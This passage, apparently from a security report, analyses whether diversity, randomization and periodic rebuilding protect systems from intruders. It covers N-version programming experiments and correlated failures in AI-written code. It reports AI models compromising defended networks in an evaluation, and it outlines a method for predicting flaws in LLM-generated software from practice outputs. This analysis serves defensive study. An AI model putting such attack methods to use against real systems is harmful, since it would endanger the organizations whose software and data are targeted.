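A defender can avoid this with *secret sharing*. An encryption key can be split into three pieces so that any two reconstruct it and one alone reveals nothing. With the pieces on separate systems, the intruder must compromise two of them, which has a probability of 0.028, and the defender can still recover the key if one system fails. This protects stored data, but a computer that has to use the data must usually reassemble the key, so an intruder who controls that computer needs only one system again.

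### How many flaws do operating systems share?

*Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) used the US National Vulnerability Database to count the flaws shared among 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2011. The table shows some of the pairs of systems. The last column leaves out flaws in optional applications and flaws that an intruder could not exploit over a network.

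| Pair | Flaws in each | Shared | Shared, remote and not in applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Windows Server 2003 | 426 and 560 | 8 | 1 |
| Red Hat and Windows Server 2003 | 444 and 560 | 2 | 1 |
| Debian and Windows Server 2008 | 213 and 334 | 0 | 0 |

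Systems from different families shared very few flaws. Under the stricter count, only seven flaws affected four or more systems. The most widespread affected six. It was in the software for TCP, a basic internet protocol, and let an attacker overload a machine but not read its data. Another affected five systems because all five used the same program to look up internet addresses. Two companies that run different operating systems can still depend on the same protocols and free software.

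Garcia and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in these counts. The database doesn't show whether an exploit exists for each flaw, or whether anyone checked all the systems that might have it. Researchers also examine popular products more closely, so a little-used system may share flaws that nobody has reported. But a shared flaw may need a different exploit on each system, in which case the counts understate the benefit of diversity.

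The figures for Linux are the most doubtful. In *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues (2019) suspect that Garcia and colleagues missed many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, because the database lists it as a separate product. In their own count for 2012 to 2017, Ubuntu and Novell's SUSE Linux shared 330 flaws, 301 of them in the kernel. Windows shared none with any of the other five systems they studied.

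The two papers also differ on whether different releases of one system provide useful diversity. Garcia and colleagues compared pairs of Debian and Red Hat releases and found that 85% of the pairs had no flaws in common, which suggested an inexpensive way to add variety. But Gorbenko and colleagues found that 62 of the 63 flaws recorded for macOS 10.13 were also in version 10.8, released five years earlier, and that about three quarters of those in Windows Server 2016 were also in the 2012 version. An old release kept for variety may also no longer receive patches from its maker.

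Gorbenko and colleagues then used real flaws to test the trade-off between availability and confidentiality. They imagined a service that sends each request to several Linux servers and compares the answers. They counted the remotely exploitable flaws that would let a single attack defeat this service.

| Servers | Stop the service | Falsify its answers | Steal its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu alone | 496 | 335 | 336 |
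| Red Hat alone | 354 | 267 | 275 |
| Novell SUSE alone | 145 | 91 | 99 |
| Novell SUSE and Red Hat | 46 | 91 | 329 |
| All three | 24 | 99 | 577 |

The three-server design had far fewer flaws that could stop the service than any single system, but nearly six times as many that could expose the data as SUSE alone. It also had more integrity flaws than the best single system, 99 against 91. The earlier calculation predicts an improvement because it assumes that the systems are equally strong and independent. Here, one system was much better than the other two, which shared many flaws.

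Some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, so a count of flaws doesn't give the probability of an attack. The design also assumes that an attacker gets one attempt before the defender finds and cleans the compromised server, but an APT that has prepared a separate exploit for each system could use them all at once.

### How well does address randomization hold up?

Many exploits make a program jump to code at a particular place in memory. If that code has moved, the jump lands in the wrong place and usually crashes the program. Fred Schneider reports that a failed attack typically stops within two to four instructions. The intruder doesn't get in, but the service may go down, which is a poor outcome for a system that has to keep running, such as military command and control.

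The intruder can also keep guessing. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham et al., 2004) describes an attack on a web server on a 32-bit Linux machine, where the code could be in any of 65,536 positions in memory. The server replaced each crashed process with a copy that had the same layout, so every wrong guess ruled out one position. The attack took 216 seconds on average to succeed.

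Choosing a new layout after every crash would only have doubled the average number of guesses, from about 32,768 to 65,536, by preventing the attacker from ruling out positions. Having more possible positions helps far more. A modern 64-bit system might choose among 2²⁸ positions, 4,096 times as many. At the same speed, the attack would take about ten days and crash the program more than 100 million times, which even an inattentive defender should notice.

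Intruders typically need two flaws to attack a program whose memory layout is well randomized. One leaks an address, so that they don't have to guess where something is in memory, and the other lets them take control. Randomization helps the defender and takes little effort because the operating system does it, but it doesn't protect against a stolen password.

*N-Variant Systems* describes a way to use synthetic diversity without keeping the memory layout secret. The defender runs two variants of a program on the same input and compares their behavior. If the variants' memory addresses never overlap, an exploit that relies on one exact address can work in only one of them, and the resulting difference in behavior reveals the attack. The system can then shut down before any data leaks. The attacker may still stop the service, so this design favors confidentiality over availability, whereas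 the three Linux servers do the opposite.

### Does it help to keep moving?

How much moving target defense helps depends on how the intruder learns where things are. An intruder searching 100 addresses for a server that stays in place finds it after 50.5 probes on average and never needs more than 100. If the server moves to a random address after every probe, the average rises to 100, so even constant movement only roughly doubles the work, as with re-randomized memory.

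Movement helps more when an attack takes a long time to prepare. If an intruder needs two weeks to map a network and the defender rearranges it every night, much of the map will be wrong before the intruder can use it. But the network's legitimate users also need to find its servers, so a directory or some other service must give their current locations. An intruder who has taken over an employee's laptop can look them up there.

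In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) argued, mainly from theoretical analysis, that the benefits of several such defenses are often much smaller than one would expect. Garcia and colleagues describe a more ambitious design by Roeder and Schneider, who built a firewall and a storage service that periodically restart each server with a newly randomized version of its program. An intruder therefore cannot spend months collecting information about one server's layout. The design does not vary the underlying operating system, so a flaw there could still affect every server.

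### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of intrusion. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update made Falcon try to read a 21st input value when only 20 existed. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

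This outage was an accident, but it is a clear case of common-mode failure. Backup servers did not help organizations that also ran Falcon on them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed every time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand. Mac and Linux computers did not receive the update.

Supplier diversity would have reduced the damage to each organization. Suppose each security supplier has a 1% chance per year of shipping an update that disables every machine it protects. A hospital with one supplier has a 1% chance of losing all its computers. If it splits them between two suppliers, it has about a 2% chance of losing half and a 0.01% chance of losing all of them in the same year. The average loss is the same, but a hospital can treat patients much more easily with half its computers than with none.

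That benefit depends on how the hospital divides the machines between the two suppliers. If one supplier protects the patient record servers and the other protects the login servers, a bad update from either could stop the whole hospital. Each essential service needs working machines in both groups.

A second supplier also gives an intruder another target. Security programs have broad privileges on the machines they protect, so an intruder who compromised either supplier's updates could steal data from half the hospital. If both halves can read the same patient records, compromising one supplier is enough to steal them.

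CrowdStrike could also have limited the damage by sending the update to a small group of machines first. Customers could already delay new versions of Falcon itself, but this kind of update went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for it. Staging costs much less than using a second supplier and protects against obvious mistakes, but not against malicious code that stays inactive until every machine has it.

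### What diversity costs

Every additional product needs patches, settings and people who understand it. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected that a company adding a second desktop system must watch for flaws in both. Schneier accepts that running two systems does not cost twice as much as running one, since some skills carry over, but argues that one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff.

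An example shows when he is right. Suppose expert staff have a 5% chance of leaving a serious mistake in the setup of a single system. With two systems, they know each one less well, so the chance of a mistake doubles to 10% for each. An intruder who needs only one badly configured system now has a 19% chance of finding one, up from 5%. An intruder who needs both has a 1% chance. Diversity still lowers the risk of a complete shutdown, but it nearly quadruples the risk of theft.

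Diversity is therefore best used selectively. An organization could run its backup server on a different operating system from its main server, or put two brands of firewall one behind the other, without varying every desktop. It has much less reason to store the same secret on three different platforms. Ross and Pillitteri concede that diversity may be impractical for smaller organizations, but these organizations can still use synthetic diversity because it doesn't need a second team of experts.

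### Does AI weaken the case?

The argument for diversity depends on a second exploit taking considerable time or money to find, which may no longer be true. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a well-defended network for a median of $168. If each exploit cost about that much, an intruder who needed one for each of three products would pay roughly $500, which would not deter a state.

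AI could also raise an intruder's chance of success against each product. If that chance rises from 10% to 50%, the chance of breaking all three rises from 0.1% to 12.5%. Diversity still helps against an intruder who needs all three, but that intruder is now a quarter as likely to succeed as against a single system, rather than a hundredth as likely. For an intruder who needs only one of the three, the chance rises from 27% to 87.5%. Diversity therefore still makes secrets harder to protect, but loses much of its advantage for keeping services running. If the same model tends to find the same kinds of mistakes in every product, the successes will not be independent, and that advantage will shrink further.

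Defenders can use the same AI tools to search all their products for flaws, check settings and prepare patches, which should reduce the cost of running several products. The effect on an organization depends largely on whether it installs the fixes before an intruder uses the flaws, which is harder with more products.

Synthetic diversity is less affected as models make flaws easier to find. A model can find mistakes by reading a program's code, but the code doesn't reveal the random layout chosen when the program starts. An attacker still has to guess the layout or find a leak that reveals it. Models also make leaks easier to find, so randomization will probably lose some of its value, but less than a second product protected only because nobody has examined it closely yet.

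## Do separately written programs fail independently?

Separately written programs do not fail independently. People who write the same program separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and so do AI models. Running several versions still makes a system more reliable, but usually by much less than if the failures were independent.

### N-version programming

The operating systems in the previous section differ because rival companies and projects built them. In *N-version programming*, an organization creates such differences deliberately. N teams write the same program from one specification without discussing it with each other. Every version then runs on each input, and a program called a voter compares the outputs and uses the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, developed the idea with Chen in the late 1970s, by analogy with spare hardware.

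The method looks very powerful if the versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails on a fraction p of inputs. The majority is wrong when at least two fail, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is 0.001, the voting system fails about three times in a million, over 300 times less often than one version. With five versions, it would fail about once in 100 million.

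The approach rests on what Avizienis called its "fundamental conjecture", that writing the programs separately would make similar errors unlikely. Some proponents went further and argued that the individual versions would need less testing, and one suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, engineers were running pairs of programs in the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the two programs disagreed. Such a pair can catch a mistake in either program unless both give the same wrong answer.

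### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the conjecture directly. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, read a set of radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

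Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each one, because a common set might have filtered out the mistakes that several versions shared. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program. A version failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 output values was wrong.

The individual programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times.

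To work out how often two or more versions should fail together by chance, Knight and Leveson started from each version's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

In the same way, they calculated P₁, the probability that exactly one version fails. The probability that at least two fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, the expected number of such cases is about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. At least three versions failed on 704 of these inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

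About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of the points. That angle is 180 degrees if the point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. Distance between the programmers did not prevent shared faults, which turned up at both universities.

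Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one short program, whose versions ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that calculations that assume versions fail independently can badly overstate the benefit of N-version programming, not that the technique fails.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and several of his former students objected to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Much of the dispute was about whether the students in the experiment had done N-version programming. Avizienis described their work as a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, although they conceded that the UCLA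 team might have chosen harder inputs.

The critics also said that their own later experiment had found very few identical faults. But they had counted faults in the code, not how often versions failed on the same input. Two programs can fail on the same unusual input because of unrelated mistakes in different parts of their code. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so Knight and Leveson argued that it left the programmers little room to differ.

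Joseph, one of the former students, raised a stronger objection. If two of three versions fail in different ways, the voter receives three different answers and can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson count this as a failure because the system has not done its job. That is reasonable for an aircraft that must keep flying, but a railway signal can turn red and a login server can refuse the login. For systems that can stop safely, counting all coincident failures overstates the danger.

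The best evidence on the main dispute came from a NASA experiment with 20 program versions, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, its development method was close to the one used at UCLA, and one of their critics, John Kelly, took part. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. Nobody had shown that a more disciplined process would make failures independent.

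### Why independent programmers make dependent programs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programs written by teams with no contact can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers, among all those who might be asked to write the program, whose versions would fail on input x. θ might be zero for an easy input and 0.3 for a confusing special case. The probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input is E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use.

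Now choose two programmers independently. On a particular input x, both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. A variance cannot be negative, so two versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two probabilities are equal only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

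Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and that no version fails on the rest.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Both fail, if independent | 0.001² | 0.000001 |
| Both actually fail | 0.01 × 0.1² | 0.0001 |

The two versions fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If one version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other version's chance of failing on it is 0.1 rather than 0.001. With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails on 0.028% of inputs. That failure rate is 3.6 times lower than a single version's, but it would be more than 300 times lower if failures were independent.

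Adding versions can even make failure more likely, because majority voting helps only on inputs that most programmers handle correctly. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a single version fails on it with probability 0.6, and a majority vote of three versions fails with probability 0.648. As the number of versions grows, the vote on that input becomes almost certain to be wrong.

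### Can different methods reduce the dependence?

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers came from the same population. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard with one method may be easy with another, so each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The formula becomes

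P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. It can be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. In the example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method, but only half of these are hard for both. The probability that both versions fail then drops from 0.0001 to 0.00005. If no input is hard for both methods, the versions never fail together, which is better than independence.

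*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a negative covariance as unlikely in practice, but adds that the Eckhardt-Lee result is then the worst case, so using different methods should help somewhat. It is hard to know in advance which methods have different hard inputs. Having students at two universities 3,000 miles apart write the programs evidently did not make different inputs hard, because both groups found the same geometry confusing.

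### How much reliability is left?

Combining versions still reduced failures considerably in the early experiments. In their reply, Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions in their experiment and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is about 17 times lower. In the NASA experiment, the rate fell from 0.006 to 0.0002, a factor of 30.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini concluded in their 2001 review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that diversity clearly brings some increase in reliability, but that researchers did not agree on how much. They also found it hard to tell how reliable any particular system was. Engineers who cannot assume that versions fail independently have to measure how dependent the failures are, which is impossible for the most critical systems. Aviation authorities, for example, want catastrophic failures to occur less than once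 in a billion hours, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years of testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates either.

The resources spent on N-version programming might do more good if spent on better testing or on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Knight and Leveson noted that almost none of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with these alternatives at equal resources.

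### An attacker looks for the hard inputs

All these failure rates assume that inputs arrive as they do in normal use, but an attacker can choose them. In the worked example, an attacker who sends only hard inputs raises the average chance that both versions fail from 0.0001 to 0.01. The real risk is higher, because a program that fails on an input usually fails on it every time. An attacker who finds one input that defeats both versions can keep using it until somebody fixes one of them.

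In Knight and Leveson's data, one of the Virginia programs failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all 323 of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely never have failed together. In random use, an operator would see a joint failure about once in 3,100 inputs. An attacker with copies of both programs could find an input that triggers one in less than an hour by trying one random input per second, and could then use that input at will.

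Attackers can also target inputs where θ is likely to be high, rather than searching at random. These include boundary values, unusual formats and cases covered by easily misread parts of the specification. For security, the average rate of joint failure therefore matters less than whether a shared failure exists and how much effort it takes to find.

Only some shared failures help an attacker. Two login programs that both crash on a strange password let nobody in. To get past a voter, the attacker needs a majority of the versions to give the same harmful answer, such as accepting a forged password. Many memory-handling flaws would also need a different exploit for each version. Shared logic errors are more dangerous because one input can produce the same wrong answer in every version. As with different operating systems, extra versions don't protect a secret that the attacker can steal by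 breaking any one of them.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes as each other?

N-version programming remained rare largely because writing a program three times costs about three times as much. Language models have made extra versions cheap, so researchers have started to test whether the versions differ enough to be useful.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models and asked each for one version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Over half of those 48 made no mistakes on a million inputs, but the others tended to fail on the same inputs. There were 429 inputs on which two or more versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

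That ratio makes the agents look more independent than they were, because one very poor version failed 10,469 times and accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. If the 17 Rust programs had failed independently, there would have been about five joint failures, but there were 419.

Most of these failures had the same cause. Two of the conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. The students 40 years earlier had also made mistakes in geometry.

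The table compares three experiments in failures per million inputs. The last column is a rough calculation that treats all versions in an experiment as equally reliable.

| Experiment | Versions | One version, average | Majority of three, average | Majority of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 | 1.5 |
| NASA | 20 | 6,000 | 200 | 110 |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 | 0.4 |

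Ron and colleagues regard the fall from 387 to 131 as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. But much of the fall came from outvoting the one very poor program, without which the average for a single program would have been 173. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed, and the rest failed on about 416 inputs each, close to the maximum of 419. This suggests that nearly all the failing groups contained at least two programs with the circle mistake. Voting removed the individual errors but left the common one, which an attacker would look for.

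A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining programs were completely correct. Voting among five raised this to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently.

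The choice of AI model mattered most. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved 24% of the possible improvement. Mixing languages helped a little, and rewording the request made almost no difference. This is roughly what one would expect from Littlewood and Miller's model if different AI models tend to fail on partly different inputs, and rewording the prompt doesn't change which inputs a model fails on. Groups of five programs drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least similar failures, achieved 69%.

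But no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time, and the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, was right 97% of the time. Adding weaker programs to a vote can cancel out the benefit of diversity.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. This is bad for security because attackers deliberately try edge cases. Stronger models had less in common with the others, and the 12 models were mostly small or already dated, so current ones may share fewer mistakes. However, the experiment by Ron and colleagues used newer models and still found a large shared error.

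### Shared vulnerabilities in AI-written code

There is less evidence about security vulnerabilities than about wrong answers to contest problems. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three office scripts: one to collect product data from websites, one to send emails and one to sort files. They found 17 kinds of vulnerability. Nine appeared in code from all three assistants, and 14 in code from at least two. For instance, every file-sorting script would let someone who could edit its settings file move documents to folders outside the intended ones.

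The study covers only nine scripts, each generated once. Claude Code, an AI tool, reviewed them under an instruction to list at most five problems per script, and nobody checked its findings by hand. It reported exactly five for each, so the counts are a poor measure of how insecure the scripts were. The overlap in the kinds of vulnerability is more informative, but two programs with the same kind may still need different attacks.

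Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, asked whether an attacker could predict a web application's flaws from the model that wrote it. Their method has three steps:

1. The attacker has the same model generate practice applications and runs automatic scanners on the code.
2. The attacker makes a table of which flaws tend to accompany each visible feature, such as a login page or a file upload.
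3. The attacker looks at the features of the real target, whose code is hidden, and reads the likely flaws from the table.

With one of the two scanners, the table correctly predicted at least one flaw in 72.5% of new applications, compared with 20.3% for the same number of random guesses. About 20 practice applications were enough for a good table. The predicted flaws are scanner warnings, and a manual check found that about a fifth to a quarter of the warnings were not real insecure patterns, so a correct prediction gives the attacker a place to start rather than a finished attack.

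Kordonsky and colleagues also tested tables made from a different model than the one that wrote the code. The share of flaws that the tables predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points on average, from roughly 62% to 46%. The researchers emphasize this drop as evidence that each model has its own patterns of flaws. The remaining 46% is at least as important for a defender who hopes to gain safety by mixing models, because it suggests that several models share many patterns.

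An attacker can therefore look for likely flaws in AI-written software before touching the target. If a company has three models write its login service, the attacker can ask the same models for many login services and search them for a mistake all three tend to make. The company can run the same search first. Before paying to run all three versions, it would need to test them against each other on edge cases, count the inputs on which they fail together, and compare how often their combined vote is wrong with how often the best single version is.

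## Does wiping and rebuilding machines remove an intruder?

Rebuilding a machine from a clean copy normally removes the intruder's software from that machine. It removes the intruder from the organization only if they have no other foothold, hold no working passwords and cannot break in again the same way.

### Ways to rebuild

The simplest method is periodic *reimaging*. An image is a complete copy of a disk, including the operating system, applications and settings. Administrators prepare one clean image. At set times, they overwrite each machine's disk with it, apply recent patches and restore the data.

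Over the years an image can pick up changes that nobody remembers making, so many organizations rebuild from code instead. Engineers list every program and setting a server needs in text files, and a build system uses these files to produce a new image. A colleague can check the text files line by line, which is hardly possible with a finished image.

With *immutable infrastructure*, nobody changes a running server at all. To install a patch, the staff replace the server:

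1. An engineer edits the text files, and a second engineer approves the change.
2. The build system produces a new image and signs it, so that other machines can check where it came from.
3. The cloud platform starts new servers from the image and tests them.
4. The platform directs incoming requests to the new servers and deletes the old ones.

Since no one has a legitimate reason to alter a running server, any alteration suggests an intruder, much as contact with a decoy does.

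A short-lived virtual machine exists for one job or a few hours. Anything on its own disk disappears with it, so databases and uploaded files have to be stored elsewhere. Rebuilding the machine does not clean that storage, so a fake user that an intruder adds to the database will still be there afterward.

The main advantage of all these methods is that nobody has to detect the compromise first. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a copy of the BRICKSTORM backdoor with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead. The intruders installed it on an internal server after the victim had begun investigating them. Before that date, investigators looking for suspicious traffic would have found none from it, but a scheduled rebuild of the server could have removed it.

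### Rebuilding on a timer

Researchers have designed systems that rebuild themselves every few minutes. In *self-cleansing intrusion tolerance*, several virtual servers take turns facing the internet. After a short time, another server takes over while the platform destroys the first and starts a clean copy. Bangalore and Sood (2009), in *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, tested a web application under various loads with and without this rotation, and found that rotation slowed responses only slightly. These load tests do not show how an intruder would cope with the rotation.

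Rotation is harder for a service that has to keep its data. Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, solved this for a service that runs as several copies, some of which an attacker may control. ("Byzantine" means that a faulty copy may do anything, including giving false answers.) With four copies, the system tolerates one bad copy, because a user accepts an answer only when two copies agree on it. Without recovery, a patient intruder could take over the copies one by one over several years. Castro and Liskov therefore restart each copy regularly:

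1. A hardware timer interrupts the copy and hands control to a small monitoring program in memory that an intruder cannot alter.
2. The machine saves its data and reboots.
3. The copy and its partners exchange new keys, so that an intruder who stole the old ones can't go on impersonating it.
4. The copy compares its data with the others' and fetches whatever is corrupt or out of date.

Only one of the four copies recovers at a time, so the service stays up. The system can survive any number of compromises over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the copies are compromised within one *window of vulnerability*. This window lasts twice the time between key changes plus the longest time between a copy's compromise and its recovery. With new keys every 15 seconds and a restart every 3.5 minutes, the window is 4 minutes.

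Castro and Liskov ran a file server this way. With a small amount of data, recoveries made it 16% slower than the same system without them. With a larger amount, each copy took up to 144 seconds to recover, the window grew to 10.5 minutes and the slowdown fell to 2%. The full system was slower than an ordinary file server without copies, by 34% with the smaller amount of data and 27% with the larger. The researchers simulated the reboots and the special hardware in software, and nobody attacked the system, so these figures also measure speed rather than security.

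The design has the usual limits of running several copies. An attacker can use a flaw they all share to defeat them within a single window, and needs access to only one copy for a few minutes to steal data.

### How short must the interval be?

Let T be the number of hours between rebuilds and a the number of hours an intruder needs for the whole attack. If the intruder gets in at a random moment, the time left before the next rebuild is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The attack succeeds if at least a hours are left, so

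P(success) = 1 − a/T if a is less than T, and 0 otherwise.

If an attack takes six hours (a = 6) and machines are rebuilt every seven (T = 7), an attempt succeeds one time in seven. The probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (6/7)¹⁰, or about 79%. Rebuilding every five hours would lower both probabilities to zero.

Both that zero and the one-in-seven chance depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. An intruder who loses access learns when the rebuild happened. If they can break in again at once, they have nearly the full seven hours, and a six-hour attack succeeds every time. The defender can prevent this by rebuilding at unpredictable times. If a rebuild is equally likely at every moment and comes every seven hours on average, the intruder's chance of success is e^(−6/7), or about 42%, whenever they enter. This is much better for the defender than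 certain failure, but worse than the 14% chance under a fixed schedule when the intruder cannot choose when to enter.

The model also assumes that the attack takes a fixed time. The attack on address randomization described earlier relied on guessing, so its duration varied, with an average of 216 seconds. If the defender rebuilt the server every 90 seconds with a new memory layout, the attacker could still try about 21% of the possible positions in each interval and would have about a 90% chance of succeeding within 15 minutes.

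More seriously, intruders can keep much of their progress, because a rebuild does not erase the passwords, network maps and files they have already copied out. Suppose breaking in takes one of the six hours and must be repeated after each rebuild, while the other five hours go to work whose results the intruder keeps. With a rebuild every three hours, an intruder who returns promptly gets two hours of useful work between rebuilds and finishes in the third interval. To stop them, the defender has to rebuild more often than once an hour, before they can finish breaking in.

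A one-terabyte file of AI model weights takes about 2.2 hours to copy at one gigabit per second. Hourly rebuilds would interrupt a theft but not prevent it, because the thief can copy the file in pieces.

A given rebuild schedule also protects less against faster attackers. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4. The table shows the formula's results for both times, assuming the defender rebuilds the whole network at once and the intruder keeps nothing.

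| Time between rebuilds | Attack needs 6 hours | Attack needs 15.4 hours | Attack needs 42.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 day | 75% | 36% | 0% |
| 1 week | 96% | 91% | 75% |
| 30 days | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Daily rebuilds would have stopped the slower model but not always the faster one. Weekly rebuilds, which are already ambitious for most organizations, would not have reliably stopped either.

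### Implants below the operating system

When a computer starts, firmware stored on a chip runs before the operating system loads. Reimaging the disk does not change the firmware, so an intruder who has altered it can reinfect the clean system as it starts.

CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive to US federal agencies in September 2025, describes a similar attack on Cisco's ASA firewalls. Intruders exploited zero-day flaws and then altered the devices' read-only memory, and their access survived both reboots and system upgrades. Cisco links the campaign to ArcaneDoor, a series of attacks identified in early 2024. The group could already alter this memory by then. CyberInsider identifies the implant that runs during boot as RayInitiator.

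Castro and Liskov's design relies on memory that an intruder cannot change without physical access to the machine. They note that most computers can be set up this way, for instance with a physical switch that blocks writing. The "read-only" memory in the Cisco firewalls had no effective barrier of this kind, which shows that defenders need to check for one.

*Secure Boot* offers some protection. At each stage of startup, the computer checks the digital signature of the next program and refuses to run it if it has been altered. CISA states that Secure Boot on Firepower, another line of Cisco security devices, would detect this change. Cloud servers have a different advantage, because an intruder inside a virtual machine would normally have to break out of it before reaching the physical computer's firmware.

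### Appliances that nobody rebuilds

In September 2025, intruders exploited flaws in a Cisco Firepower device at a US agency, which later installed Cisco's fixes. According to The Record's *CISA* (2026), they returned in March 2026 without exploiting the flaws again, using a backdoor called FIRESTARTER that they had planted before the update.

According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, FIRESTARTER survives a normal reboot of the device by detecting the shutdown, saving a copy of itself under the name of a log file and adding itself to the list of programs that run at startup. After the restart, it restores the original list and deletes the extra copy. Pulling out the power cord removes the backdoor because it has no time to take these steps.

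Cisco (2026) strongly recommends reimaging rather than cutting the power, which can corrupt the disk. Patching closed the vulnerability but did not remove the intruder, and neither did an ordinary reboot. A full reimage removes the backdoor, so the case supports rebuilding. However, few organizations reimage their firewalls unless they already suspect an intrusion. CISA ordered agencies to hard-reset the listed models by 30 April 2026 (SecurityWeek, 2026), seven months after its first directive.

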